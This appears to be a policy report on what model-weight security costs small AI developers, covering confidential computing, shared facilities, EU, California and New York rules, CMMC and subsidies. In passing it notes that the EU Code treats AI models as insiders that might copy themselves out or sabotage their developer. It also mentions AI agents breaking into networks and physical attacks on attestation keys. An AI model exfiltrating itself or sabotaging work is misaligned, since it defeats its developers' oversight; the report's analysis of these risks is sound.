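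Microsoft Azure seems to charge no premium for confidential machines. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* lists the confidential version at $6.98 an hour in one eastern US region, and Holori's *Azure standard nc40adsh100 v5 Price* lists the ordinary version at the same price in a neighbouring region. At these prices, running one confidential chip all year costs about $105,000 from Google and $61,000 from Microsoft.

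The 30-person start-up in the earlier budgets spends $2 million a year on computing. If it moved all of that computing to confidential machines at Google, the surcharge and the slowdown would add 23 to 33 percent, or roughly $450,000 to $670,000 a year. Without the surcharge, the same slowdown would add $230,000 to $420,000. On well-tuned B200 chips at no extra charge, the added cost could be as low as $20,000 to $60,000.

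The size of the machines may be a bigger obstacle than the price. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* lists confidential H100s only on a one-chip machine, in three locations. Microsoft's *nccadsh100v5 series* also lists one chip per machine, with 94 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 60 gigabytes and fits, but one with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes and doesn't fit unless the developer compresses it.

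That is enough for many smaller developers to run their products, but not to train a large model, which usually requires many chips that constantly exchange data. Asad and Grunseid note that the protection blocks the fastest way of sending data between servers, but they didn't measure how much this would slow training.

### What the chips don't protect against

The SL5 draft standard objects that the AI chip still depends on a protected processor and that the vendors don't claim to protect against physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's design, reports that the protected virtual machine on the processor holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the AI chip and can fully configure that chip. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection can therefore get at the weights without breaking the chip's.

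In 2025, researchers with physical access to a server extracted the secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. They could then run work outside the protected area while still passing NVIDIA's checks. A key server that relied on attestation alone could send the key that decrypts the weights to a machine compromised this way.

The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's report on the attack. An OC1 amateur could afford that, though getting into a cloud provider's data centre is much harder. The researchers also used the equipment to expose encrypted data on AMD's processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because its product was never meant to stop physical attacks.

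The weights are also unencrypted inside the AI chip's memory. Jain and colleagues explain that the chip controls who may read this memory, but that encrypting it would make every calculation too slow. Their partial remedy is software that scatters the weights around the memory so that a stolen snapshot is hard to piece together. It needs no special hardware and hardly slows the model, but they aim only to make theft harder.

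How much these weaknesses matter depends on who has the machine. In a large provider's data centre, an attacker needs an accomplice on the staff or a government that can order the provider to cooperate. On a customer's premises, the customer has unlimited physical access. Confidential computing therefore gives the least protection to copies held by customers, which are the ones a start-up would most like to protect with it. It would still stop an overeager employee, but not a customer determined to get the weights.

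Developers that sell confidential services acknowledge limits of this kind. *Security Model*, from the Canadian AI company Cohere, lists physical attacks among the remaining risks, along with the ability of whoever runs the machines to switch them off. The technology is still useful. Jain and colleagues say most models run without it, which leaves the data passing between processor and chip unencrypted, and they cite research that rebuilt a model exactly from that traffic.

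For a smaller developer, confidential computing is a good addition to SL3, especially against a provider's curious employees or an intruder in its software. It doesn't provide SL4, because RAND's standard for that level also calls for the enclave to withstand physical attacks.

### Which shared facilities exist

Smaller developers could also share a facility with others in the same position. Some of these facilities exist, but they serve other purposes.

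Some American universities run secure enclaves, which are protected parts of the campus network, for medical records or restricted defence research. These enclaves commonly follow the 110 controls of NIST SP 800-171, which RAND also recommends at SL3. They generally serve the university's own researchers and their partners, and each university sets its own charges. Enclaves for defence research may exclude foreign students, who can make up much of an AI lab.

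A campus enclave would need many users to be affordable. SL3 with RAND's full team of 24 security staff costs about $5.1 million a year at the low prices used earlier. If ten labs split that, each would pay $510,000, or about a third of the example lab's $1.5 million budget. With 40 labs, each would pay about $127,000, or 8.5 percent. Few universities have 40 labs with weights worth protecting, so several universities would probably have to share one enclave.

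Public research computing is another option. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme in 2024 that gives American researchers free computing time, and the European Union's AI Factories offer free time to start-ups. Applicants usually have to describe a project and be awarded time. These programmes exist to provide computing, so a developer shouldn't assume that they meet SL3. Administrators and other users of a shared supercomputer may be able to reach files that the developer hasn't encrypted.

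Government-owned facilities built for AI models are still only a proposal. Nevo wants the US Defense or Energy Department to start with small pilot sites to test the equipment, train staff and run sensitive models for government clients. Larger facilities would follow, owned by the government and run by contractors, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. No site of this kind seems to be open to smaller developers, so there is no price list.

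Nevo's idea of using the pilot sites as emergency shelters would suit a small biology lab better than building its own SL4 facility for one dangerous model. The site would need to be ready before anyone discovered such a model, and someone would have to decide which models qualify. The lab would also have to prevent theft during the move and destroy every other copy, because the site can't protect a model that has already been stolen or is still stored elsewhere.

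A lab that doesn't need to run its model for a while can do something similar today by encrypting the weights, deleting all other copies and keeping the key offline, perhaps divided between two people. This costs almost nothing, though it can't undo an earlier theft.

| Option | Does it exist? | Who may use it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | Yes | Any customer | Normal rates |
| Confidential cloud machines | Yes, mostly small ones | Any customer, where available | No premium to about 10%, plus the slowdown |
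| University enclaves | At some universities | Their researchers and partners | Set by each university |
| Public research computing | Yes | Approved researchers and some start-ups | Often free |
| Government-owned AI facility | Proposed | Not settled | None yet |
| Emergency site for dangerous models | Proposed | Not settled | None yet |

Developers can share security knowledge for much less money than secure buildings. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Confidential computing came fourth for importance and public-private partnerships sixth. A free collection of trusted security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, but the firm is unlikely to make much money from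 a free collection.

### How a tenant can check the security

A ten-person start-up can't inspect a data centre itself, so it needs someone else to check the data centre against a standard. No such standard is ready for AI data centres. NIST's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, says the field lacks established standards, guidelines and best practices.

The draft is a first step towards one. It starts from NIST's existing security work on scientific supercomputers and examines how AI differs. It divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. Its advice includes logging every question and answer to detect attempts to copy a model, and requiring human approval for critical actions. It also mentions limiting how fast data can enter or leave high-security sites.

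The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, power, cooling, staff and suppliers to separate work, although a shared facility would need rules on these too. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026, and the document is only a preliminary step towards later guidelines. A start-up that needs a provider in 2027 will therefore probably have to choose one without a finished standard.

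The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding AI-specific rules to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and Thiergart and colleagues built their SL5 draft the same way. This should make it easier for providers to adapt the controls they already have. However, the foundation studied data centres with a single owner and a single tenant, whereas smaller developers would share a data centre with other tenants.

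Until there is a standard, a start-up can at least ask who can change the software on the machines it rents, whether other tenants use the same chips, and whether an outside firm has checked the answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a third party that reviewed the design of an Amazon system, which Amazon says prevents its own staff from reaching customers' data.

### Splitting the bill

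Suppose, for illustration, that a shared facility has fixed security costs of $60 million a year. If 20 tenants split them equally, each pays $3 million a year, plus the cost of moving in. Each tenant's share depends heavily on the number of tenants.

| Tenants | Each pays per year | Share of the 30-person start-up's $7.9 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $7.5 million | 95% |
| 20 | $3.0 million | 38% |
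| 40 | $1.5 million | 19% |
| 76 | $0.8 million | 10% |

With eight tenants, a start-up would pay about as much as it would for the priced parts of its own SL4. With 20, it would save more than half, but the $3 million it would pay is still well over a third of its budget and twice the budget of the example university lab. The start-up would also have to adapt its research tools, which cost between $99,000 and $793,000 in the SL3 budget, and keep paying for the security of its own office and accounts.

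Larger tenants could pay more, but they would have a reason to leave if the facility charged them much more than they would spend on the same security alone. A 200-person company with a $60 million computing bill could meet the priced parts of SL4 by itself for about $11 million a year. If it paid the facility that much, the other 19 tenants would still owe about $2.6 million each.

The facility would also be vulnerable to tenants leaving. If five of the 20 left, each remaining tenant's bill would rise from $3 million to $4 million, and more might leave as a result. So tenants would probably have to sign contracts for several years, and many start-ups can't be sure they will last that long.

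### A richer target

A facility that stores many developers' models is a more valuable target than one that stores a single model. If it holds twenty models and each theft would cost the owner $50 million, the potential losses total $1 billion, equal to RAND's budget ceiling for an OC5 operation. NIST expects attackers to target shared environments more as demand for AI grows. The Fireworks breaches, which reached data from both Uber and Notion, show how a breach at one host can affect several customers.

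Sharing can still be safer overall. Suppose 20 developers guard their own weights, and each faces an independent 10 percent chance of theft a year. On average, thieves would steal two models a year, and the chance of at least one theft would be 88 percent. If the developers instead shared a facility with a 2 percent annual chance of a breach that exposed everything, the average would fall to 0.4 models a year. They would, however, take on a 2 percent chance each year of losing all 20 models at once.

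The facility would lose its advantage in average losses only if its greater value attracted enough extra attacks to raise the chance of a breach from 2 to 10 percent. Separating tenants well would help, because a thief who broke into one model's enclave would have to start again for the next.

### Dependence on a few landlords

Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as major cloud providers with confidential computing. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA has about 92 percent of the market for AI chips. A serious flaw in one company's product could therefore expose many developers at once, and a small customer has little power to demand a fix. A start-up that has built its tools around one provider's enclaves would also find it expensive to leave when the price goes up.

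A government that owned the facility could give its own projects priority, refuse a developer for political reasons, or close the facility after an election. Foreign developers might not be allowed in, or might be unwilling to hand their weights to another country's government. Confidential computing wouldn't reassure them much, because the chips don't protect against someone with physical access, which the building's owner has.

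These objections are strongest for a developer whose whole business depends on the facility. They are weaker for a lab that needs a safe place for one dangerous model, because its alternatives are to guard the model badly or delete it.

### Slower research

Research inside a shared facility would be slower than on a developer's own machines, even with chips that run at nearly full speed. Confidential computing disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because those tools could leak data. The SL5 draft's code-signing rule would add to the delays.

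Suppose each of the 20 tenants has 20 technical employees who each submit one code change a day, and each change takes 15 minutes to review. That is 100 hours of reviewing every working day, or about 13 full-time reviewers. At $95 an hour, they would cost around $2.5 million a year, a small part of the $60 million. But researchers would still have to wait for approval, and one tenant's rush before a product launch would hold up the other 19.

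A start-up can avoid much of this by using the facility only for finished models and experimenting elsewhere, but it then has to protect the research copies separately. SL2 or SL3 with rented confidential machines is probably enough for an ordinary commercial model. If the model could help cause mass deaths, however, an unprotected research copy would make the secure site almost pointless, so the team would have to accept slower work or stop developing the model.

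## What happens if the law requires strong security?

The laws passed so far would hardly change what most smaller developers spend on security, because they apply mainly to companies that train very large models. They would not cover a small team with a dangerous biological model. A law that required SL3 of everyone would cover that team, but it would also make an eight-person start-up spend at least a third of its budget protecting a model that may be harmless.

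Four sets of rules deal directly with the security of AI models. Three of them sort developers by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train their models, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Developers covered | Treatment of small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Those with the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to be any above 10^25 operations | Simpler reports and management structures |
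| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Those with general-purpose models above 10^26 operations | Most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | Most duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | Enacted in December 2025, but the Pentagon has to write the detailed rules | Suppliers of AI to the Pentagon | The Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits |

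### The European list

The EU's rules are the most detailed. The AI Act requires extra precautions for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Companies can comply by following the Code of Practice or by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code's security measures are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025.

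A company that signs the Code first sets a "Security Goal", which lists the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, which is roughly RAND's OC3. It must include states only if the company expects them to attack. The Code also counts AI models as potential insiders, because a model might copy itself to outside computers or sabotage its developer's work.

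The company then has to protect its unreleased weights. It keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypts the copies, limits how fast data can leave through any interface to the weights, and runs background checks on people who could read or change them. It also checks its training data for signs of tampering. Most of this resembles SL3, but integrity tests for staff and confidential computing come from SL4. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". A company can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

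The Code allows small firms to write shorter reports, put one board member in charge of risk instead of a committee, and ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside testing. But it does not relax its security measures for them. A 30-person start-up with a covered model would therefore face roughly the full cost of SL3, which is 10 to 46 percent of its budget.

Two exemptions help developers of open-weight models. The security measures don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. They also end once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The first exemption makes economic sense, but it is harder to apply to a model that is worse than the downloadable ones at most tasks and better at biology.

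Under the second exemption, a developer could end its security duties by publishing a dangerous model. A separate commitment mostly prevents this by allowing a release only if the developer has found the risks acceptable.

### California, New York and the Pentagon

California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't set a level of security. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A company could meet that requirement with either SL2 or SL4.

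The law places lighter duties on developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations but have less than $500 million in revenue. They must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents within 15 days. Weight theft counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the law won't do much to fill the gaps in the public record of thefts.

Fines under SB 53 go up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The parts of SL4 that have been priced would cost a 200-person company about $11 million a year, so a company that had promised SL4 might find it cheaper to break the promise and pay a few fines.

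New York's law is similar. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a theft that causes death or injury, and that the reports will be exempt from the state's public records law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million, and that a comparable Illinois law starts in 2027. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

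There is no equivalent federal law yet. The proposed FRONTIER Act had not reached a committee vote by late August 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one congressman wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the bill after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face.

The Pentagon's rules could affect a ten-person company much sooner, because they depend on who buys the model. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must tailor the rules to their costs and benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the framework will then become part of defence contracts and CMMC, and will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon.

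The neighbouring section 1512 covers AI that the Pentagon itself uses and requires a policy against threats such as poisoned data, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). No final version of the section 1513 framework seems to exist yet, so a start-up can't work out what complying would cost.

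Selecting developers by their customers is a sensible way to find those that a state might attack. A start-up that sells a radar model to the Pentagon is a more likely target than one that sells a customer-service chatbot, even if both models are the same size.

Congress is also considering a lighter Senate bill from October 2026, which would create reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

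### Who crosses a computing threshold?

Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, according to a common rule of thumb. A model with seven billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^23 operations, or a sixteenth of the EU threshold.

The cost of a training run depends on the chips. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million. The table applies those prices to the example developers from the budget comparison, assuming that each spends its whole yearly computing budget on one run.

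| Developer | Computing per year | Largest possible run | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | $0.3 million | 2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Early start-up | $0.4 million | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 30-person start-up | $2 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Open-weight non-profit | $10 million | 7 × 10^24 | No, but close | No |
| Open-weight company | $60 million | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

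Mistral could afford to cross both thresholds. California's heavier duties would then apply only if its revenue were high enough, and the €3 billion it raised from investors doesn't count as revenue. A young company could therefore have billions in funding and a model worth stealing without being required to publish a security plan under SB 53.

Many smaller developers adapt someone else's model. California includes the original training run when it measures the computing used to train a model. But a company seems to count as a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to reach the law's threshold. A start-up that spends $50,000 adapting a giant open-weight model should therefore be outside the law.

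Fixed thresholds come to cover smaller companies as chips improve. If the price of an operation halved, the non-profit in the table could cross the EU threshold without spending more. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's security chapter had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. One company can have many models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the chairs were worried enough to ask the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to narrow the chapter's scope.

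### What Anthropic's figures do to the thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of these models had advanced the state of the art. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum, that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

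SB 53 defines a "model weight" as a number in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained even one such model must publish a framework, but the framework has to cover only its frontier models. Some of the best models in the world are apparently below the threshold. California doesn't require Anthropic to protect them, though the company may well do so anyway.

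Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes it trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, since laboratories usually keep their training compute secret.

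Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25, while the chairs of the EU drafting group feared that 10^25 would soon catch too many models. Both can be right, because better methods let a company build a very capable model with less computing, and cheaper chips let more companies use a lot of computing to build ordinary models. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the very capable models but also more of the ordinary ones, while raising it would exempt more of both.

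Changes in training methods are also making the amount of computing used to train a model a worse guide to its danger. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training used to account for 90 to 99 percent of that computing. Developers now rely heavily on later training, text written by other models and distillation, and the rules often don't count the computing these use. A small model distilled from a large one can have much of the large model's ability with a tiny fraction of its counted computing.

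Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months on average. If that rate still holds, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. In about four years, the 30-person start-up could train a model of that ability on its current budget. The threshold would then be about 70 times too high to cover that model.

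Legislators use training compute anyway because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and by the time the results are in, a thief may already have the weights. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended compute for this reason, but only as a first filter that regulators should update and combine with other measures. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

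### A dangerous model in a small lab

A university lab that trains a model to predict which mutations make a virus spread more easily would escape all of these rules unless it sold the model to the Pentagon. Its model is far too small to meet any of the thresholds, and its revenue is close to zero. Lowering the thresholds probably wouldn't bring the model under California's law or the EU Code, because California's law covers only models that can do a wide range of tasks and the EU Code covers only general-purpose models.

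This was partly deliberate. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it wrote in the same act that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation.

There is a precedent for a rule that could have covered smaller developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At the prices used above, a training run of that size costs about $140,000, which the example university lab could afford.

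A threshold that low would also cover models that design enzymes for washing powder. A better rule might depend on the training data, for example by covering anyone who trains on unpublished experiments that made a pathogen more dangerous. A lab would know before training whether the rule applied, which is also the main advantage of a computing threshold. But someone would have to maintain a list of dangerous data, and an attacker could use the list to learn what to look for.

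Most harmless models also fall outside the security requirements. No ordinary start-up in the table comes near California's threshold, and the EU exempts a model from its security measures if a better one is free to download. The requirements could hurt the 200-person open-weight company most. If its new model is better than every free one, it has to meet the EU's security measures until it publishes the weights. SL3 would cost it 5 to 23 percent of its budget, to protect weights that it might keep secret for only a few months. Even if its model is exempt from these measures, the company has to assess the model's risks and write reports for the AI Office.

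### Voluntary promises

Twelve companies have published their own safety frameworks, most of them after governments and companies met in Seoul in 2024 to discuss AI safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

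The median score was 21 percent for risk treatment, a category that includes both protection against theft and filters against misuse. Stelling and her colleagues assessed what the companies had written down, so a company with excellent security but a short document would score badly.

The frameworks' wording probably matters more than their scores. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some companies weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Several measure their risk against that of competitors, so if one company lowers its standards, the others have an excuse to do the same.

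Under California's law, a large company can be liable for breaking its own framework. This could easily lead companies to make vaguer promises, because a promise of "appropriate" protection is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to keep weights on isolated machines. Stelling and her colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also bans misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, which should at least discourage empty boasts.

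The EU's list avoids some of this because it describes specific measures. A regulator can check whether a register of copies exists, but would find it much harder to check whether a company that skipped confidential computing was right to think it inappropriate.

Voluntary frameworks hardly affect smaller developers, because almost none of them have published one. They could start with the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a simpler document that sets out basic security principles for AI systems and for organisations of any size that build or use them.

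### What CMMC did to small contractors

CMMC, the Pentagon's scheme for checking its contractors' security, is the closest real-world test of a security mandate on small firms. About 230,000 of the roughly 337,000 contractors it affects (68 percent) are small.

Since 10 November 2025, a contract rule in the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* has barred the Pentagon from awarding a contract to a bidder that lacks the required CMMC status. The rule is being phased in over three years. The Pentagon refused a request to give new bidders extra time, but they can still get conditional approval.

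Critics expected CMMC to make small firms leave defence work, delay bidding or sell themselves to larger companies. There is very little evidence on whether this happened, and nobody seems to have published a count of firms that did any of these. Firms that decide not to bid leave no record, and most small contractors never faced the full cost because the Pentagon suspended the wider use of outside assessments in July 2026, eight months after the contract rule began.

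A rough calculation shows that firms with small defence sales would have a reason to leave. To cover the Pentagon's estimate of $104,670 for three years of Level 2 certification, a small contractor that keeps 8 percent of its sales as profit would need about $1.3 million in defence sales over that time. If it also had to install and run the controls, it would need about $6.1 million, or $2 million a year. At the same profit margin, a machine shop that sells the Pentagon $500,000 of parts a year could barely pay for certification and could not also pay for the controls.

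Firms with little defence business are therefore the most likely to leave, and many AI start-ups are among them. A start-up with $200,000 of Pentagon work and plenty of commercial customers would probably stop selling to the Pentagon. A start-up whose model is useful only to the military would have to stay and raise its price.

CMMC exempts contracts that are solely for off-the-shelf products. A start-up that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to other customers might therefore avoid CMMC for now, but the section 1513 framework could change that.

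The scheme's earlier history is better evidence than its first eight months. For years contractors mostly checked their own compliance, and all ten in the 2022 review were in breach. Requiring security without outside checks seems to have done little to improve it. Lawmakers writing a rule on weight security would probably have to choose between trusting developers to comply, which is cheap, and requiring more reliable inspections that small firms struggle to pay for.

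### The case for a legal requirement

The best argument for a mandate is that it stops companies from gaining an advantage by cutting security. Suppose two start-ups compete for the same customers. Good security would cost each of them $1 million a year and prevent an average of $1.2 million in losses from theft. If one start-up skips security and spends the money on research, it takes $1.5 million of business from the other.

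| | Gain or loss for the first start-up | Gain or loss for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay for security | +$0.2 million | +$0.2 million |
| Only the first pays | −$1.3 million | +$1.5 million |
| Neither pays | $0 | $0 |

Each start-up does better by skipping security, whatever the other does, so neither pays for it. A law that required both to pay for it would leave each $200,000 better off, not counting the benefit to the public.

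The result depends on the law covering every serious competitor. If a third start-up operates in a country without such a law and takes $1.5 million of business from each of the other two, they each lose $1.3 million. Many smaller developers compete with free Chinese models, which American and European legislators can't easily regulate. A mandate on smaller developers could therefore move customers to less secure companies. This objection is weaker for sales to governments, because a government can require the same security from every supplier, including foreign ones.

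A mandate would also help customers who care about security. A hospital that buys a model trained on patient data can't see how well the developer protects the model, so a careful start-up has trouble charging more than a careless one. A legal minimum that someone checks would give the hospital a reason to trust small suppliers it has never heard of. Voluntary certification could provide much of the same assurance, but only if enough customers asked for it.

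### The case against

Security has high fixed costs, so a uniform requirement favours large companies. The cheap version of SL3 takes 34 percent of the early start-up's budget and 5 percent of the 200-person company's. If the law required it of both, the early start-up would have a strong reason to sell itself to a larger company. Fewer independent developers would mean fewer places to attack, which might improve security, but each remaining company would be a more valuable target.

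The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as all three state laws do. This works well for ordinary models but fails for the university lab with the virus model, because that model's danger doesn't depend on the size of its developer. An exemption can also discourage growth, since a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on several new duties at once, but the cost is probably too small to change the plans of companies that large.

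Critics also worry that compliance work will replace security work. If a two-person security team spends a month preparing documents for an inspector, it can't spend that month looking for stray copies of the weights. In the government's estimates for a small CMMC contractor, about a fifth of the money spent on Level 2 over three years goes to proving that the controls are in place. The required controls can also become outdated. Someone writing a rule in 2024 might have assumed that only a skilled team could break into a hardened network, but in 2026 an AI model broke into one for $168.

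A law could instead set a goal and let each company decide how to reach it. The EU Code partly does this by accepting substitutes for its listed measures, but the company has to show that its substitute works. A large laboratory has specialists who can make that case, while a ten-person start-up would probably prefer a list it can follow, even if a few items on it waste money.

The cheapest mandate would require every developer to meet a low minimum, such as SL1. This would cost the 30-person start-up about $57,000 a year, or 0.7 percent of its budget, compared with about 2.6 percent for the early start-up and 3.5 percent for the university lab. Attackers in 2026 mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, so SL1 could prevent a fair number of break-ins, but it would do very little to stop an insider or a professional gang.

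If the law required SL4 only for dangerous models, it would exempt nearly every start-up. But the priced parts of SL4 cost about five times the university lab's whole budget, so the law would effectively ban such a lab from developing those models. A ban may be justified for some models, but it would be better to ban them openly than to require security that the lab cannot buy.

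## Should governments pay for it?

Governments could help small labs pay for security that the law requires but the labs can't afford. For a dangerous model, a government would have good reason to do so, since the public gets most of the benefit of protecting it. Giving cash to every small developer would be expensive. Covering the Pentagon's estimate of CMMC Level 3 engineering costs for 100 developers would take $417 million over three years. Free services and public research would cost far less per developer, though hardly anyone has measured how well they work.

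### Ways to pay

The simplest way for governments to pay is through a grant or a cheap loan. CSIS proposes both for small defence contractors facing CMMC, including ten-year loans that the government might forgive if the firm meets performance targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grants that small manufacturers and defence suppliers can spend on CMMC compliance. A loan suits a one-off cost, such as building the narrow interface to the weights, but is a poor way to cover salaries, which fall due every year.

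Tax credits reach fewer small developers. A start-up that makes a loss owes no tax on profits, so a credit is worth nothing to it that year unless the government pays it out in cash. Universities usually don't pay this tax.

Governments can also provide services. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the US military's Cyber Command to test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them as a hostile state would, using unknown software flaws and physical break-ins. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, proposes classified threat briefings, official guidance, and a centre where AI companies would share warnings. These proposals are mostly aimed at leading laboratories. A ten-person start-up probably wouldn't count as strategically important, and it can't use a classified briefing if none of its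 staff has a security clearance.

Public research could make security cheaper for everyone. Nevo wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop mathematical checks that organisations without specialists could run on AI software. IAPS proposes two new DARPA programme managers, one for AI hardware and one for physical supply chains, plus small-business research grants and prizes. Smaller developers would benefit indirectly, through safer rented chips and free software, and the software could help sooner. Brundage proposes a free design for the narrow interface. If it halved the work of building one, 100 developers would save between $5 million and $40 million.

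University labs would gain most from a budget line for security in their research grants. Before anyone trains a model, the funder could also ask what it might do. GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025) mentions a December 2024 guide that helps US agencies build cybersecurity into all their grant programmes. In Britain, the NCSC (2024) set up a team that encourages funders and investors in fields such as AI and biology to reward or require good security. But a funder that supports 20 labs at $1.5 million a year each could support only 17 on the same budget if it also paid about $253,000 a year for SL2 at each one.

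Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a high security level. Both incentives would go to whoever owns the data centre. If electricity made up a tenth of the 30-person start-up's $2 million computing bill, and its provider passed on a 20 percent electricity discount in full, the start-up would save $40,000 a year, about 5 percent of the cost of the cheap version of SL3.

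### What AI developers can get now

British start-ups can apply for a subsidised security review. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, the government pays £2,500, the company pays £500, and an approved reviewer visits the site and recommends improvements. More than 300 grants are available until the end of January 2027. The government plans to reach up to 1,000 companies by 2029, which would cost it up to £2.5 million.

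The grant doesn't pay for a penetration test or for fixing problems the reviewer finds. Many companies could still learn something from a review. When it launched the scheme, the UK government said 39 percent of companies had only one protective measure and 55 percent didn't screen new staff. British firms can also join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts them to possible attacks on their networks. In an open letter, ministers urged company boards to sign up, according to DSIT (2026), the UK's technology department.

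American start-ups can get more, but only if they work for the Pentagon. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services* lists four free services for any company that has a defence contract or subcontract, or access to non-public defence information:

- A filter stops the company's computers from connecting to websites that the NSA or commercial firms know to be malicious.
- A scan finds the machines that outsiders can reach over the internet and ranks their weaknesses.
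- NSA analysts share intelligence that isn't public.
- An AI-run penetration test plays an outside attacker or a malicious insider, then repeats the attack after the company has fixed the problem.

These would cover a useful part of SL2. The filter might cut off a thief who already controls a machine inside the company, if the NSA knows which server the thief uses, but it wouldn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

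No comparable federal service seems to exist for AI developers without defence work. Extending the automated tests to them might be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's test network had a median computing cost of $168 a run. At that rate, one run a week for each of 100 developers would cost about $870,000 a year. The government would also need people to set up the tests safely and explain the results.

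### What similar schemes have achieved

The table covers four public schemes that help organisations with security. Three are for small firms or defence contractors, and the American grants are for state and local governments.

| Scheme | Uptake | Public cost | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Funded Cyber Essentials | 525 organisations by August 2024 | No published total found | 90% of those who gave feedback felt more confident |
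| US state and local grants | 839 projects by August 2024 | $172 million | No measured effect found |
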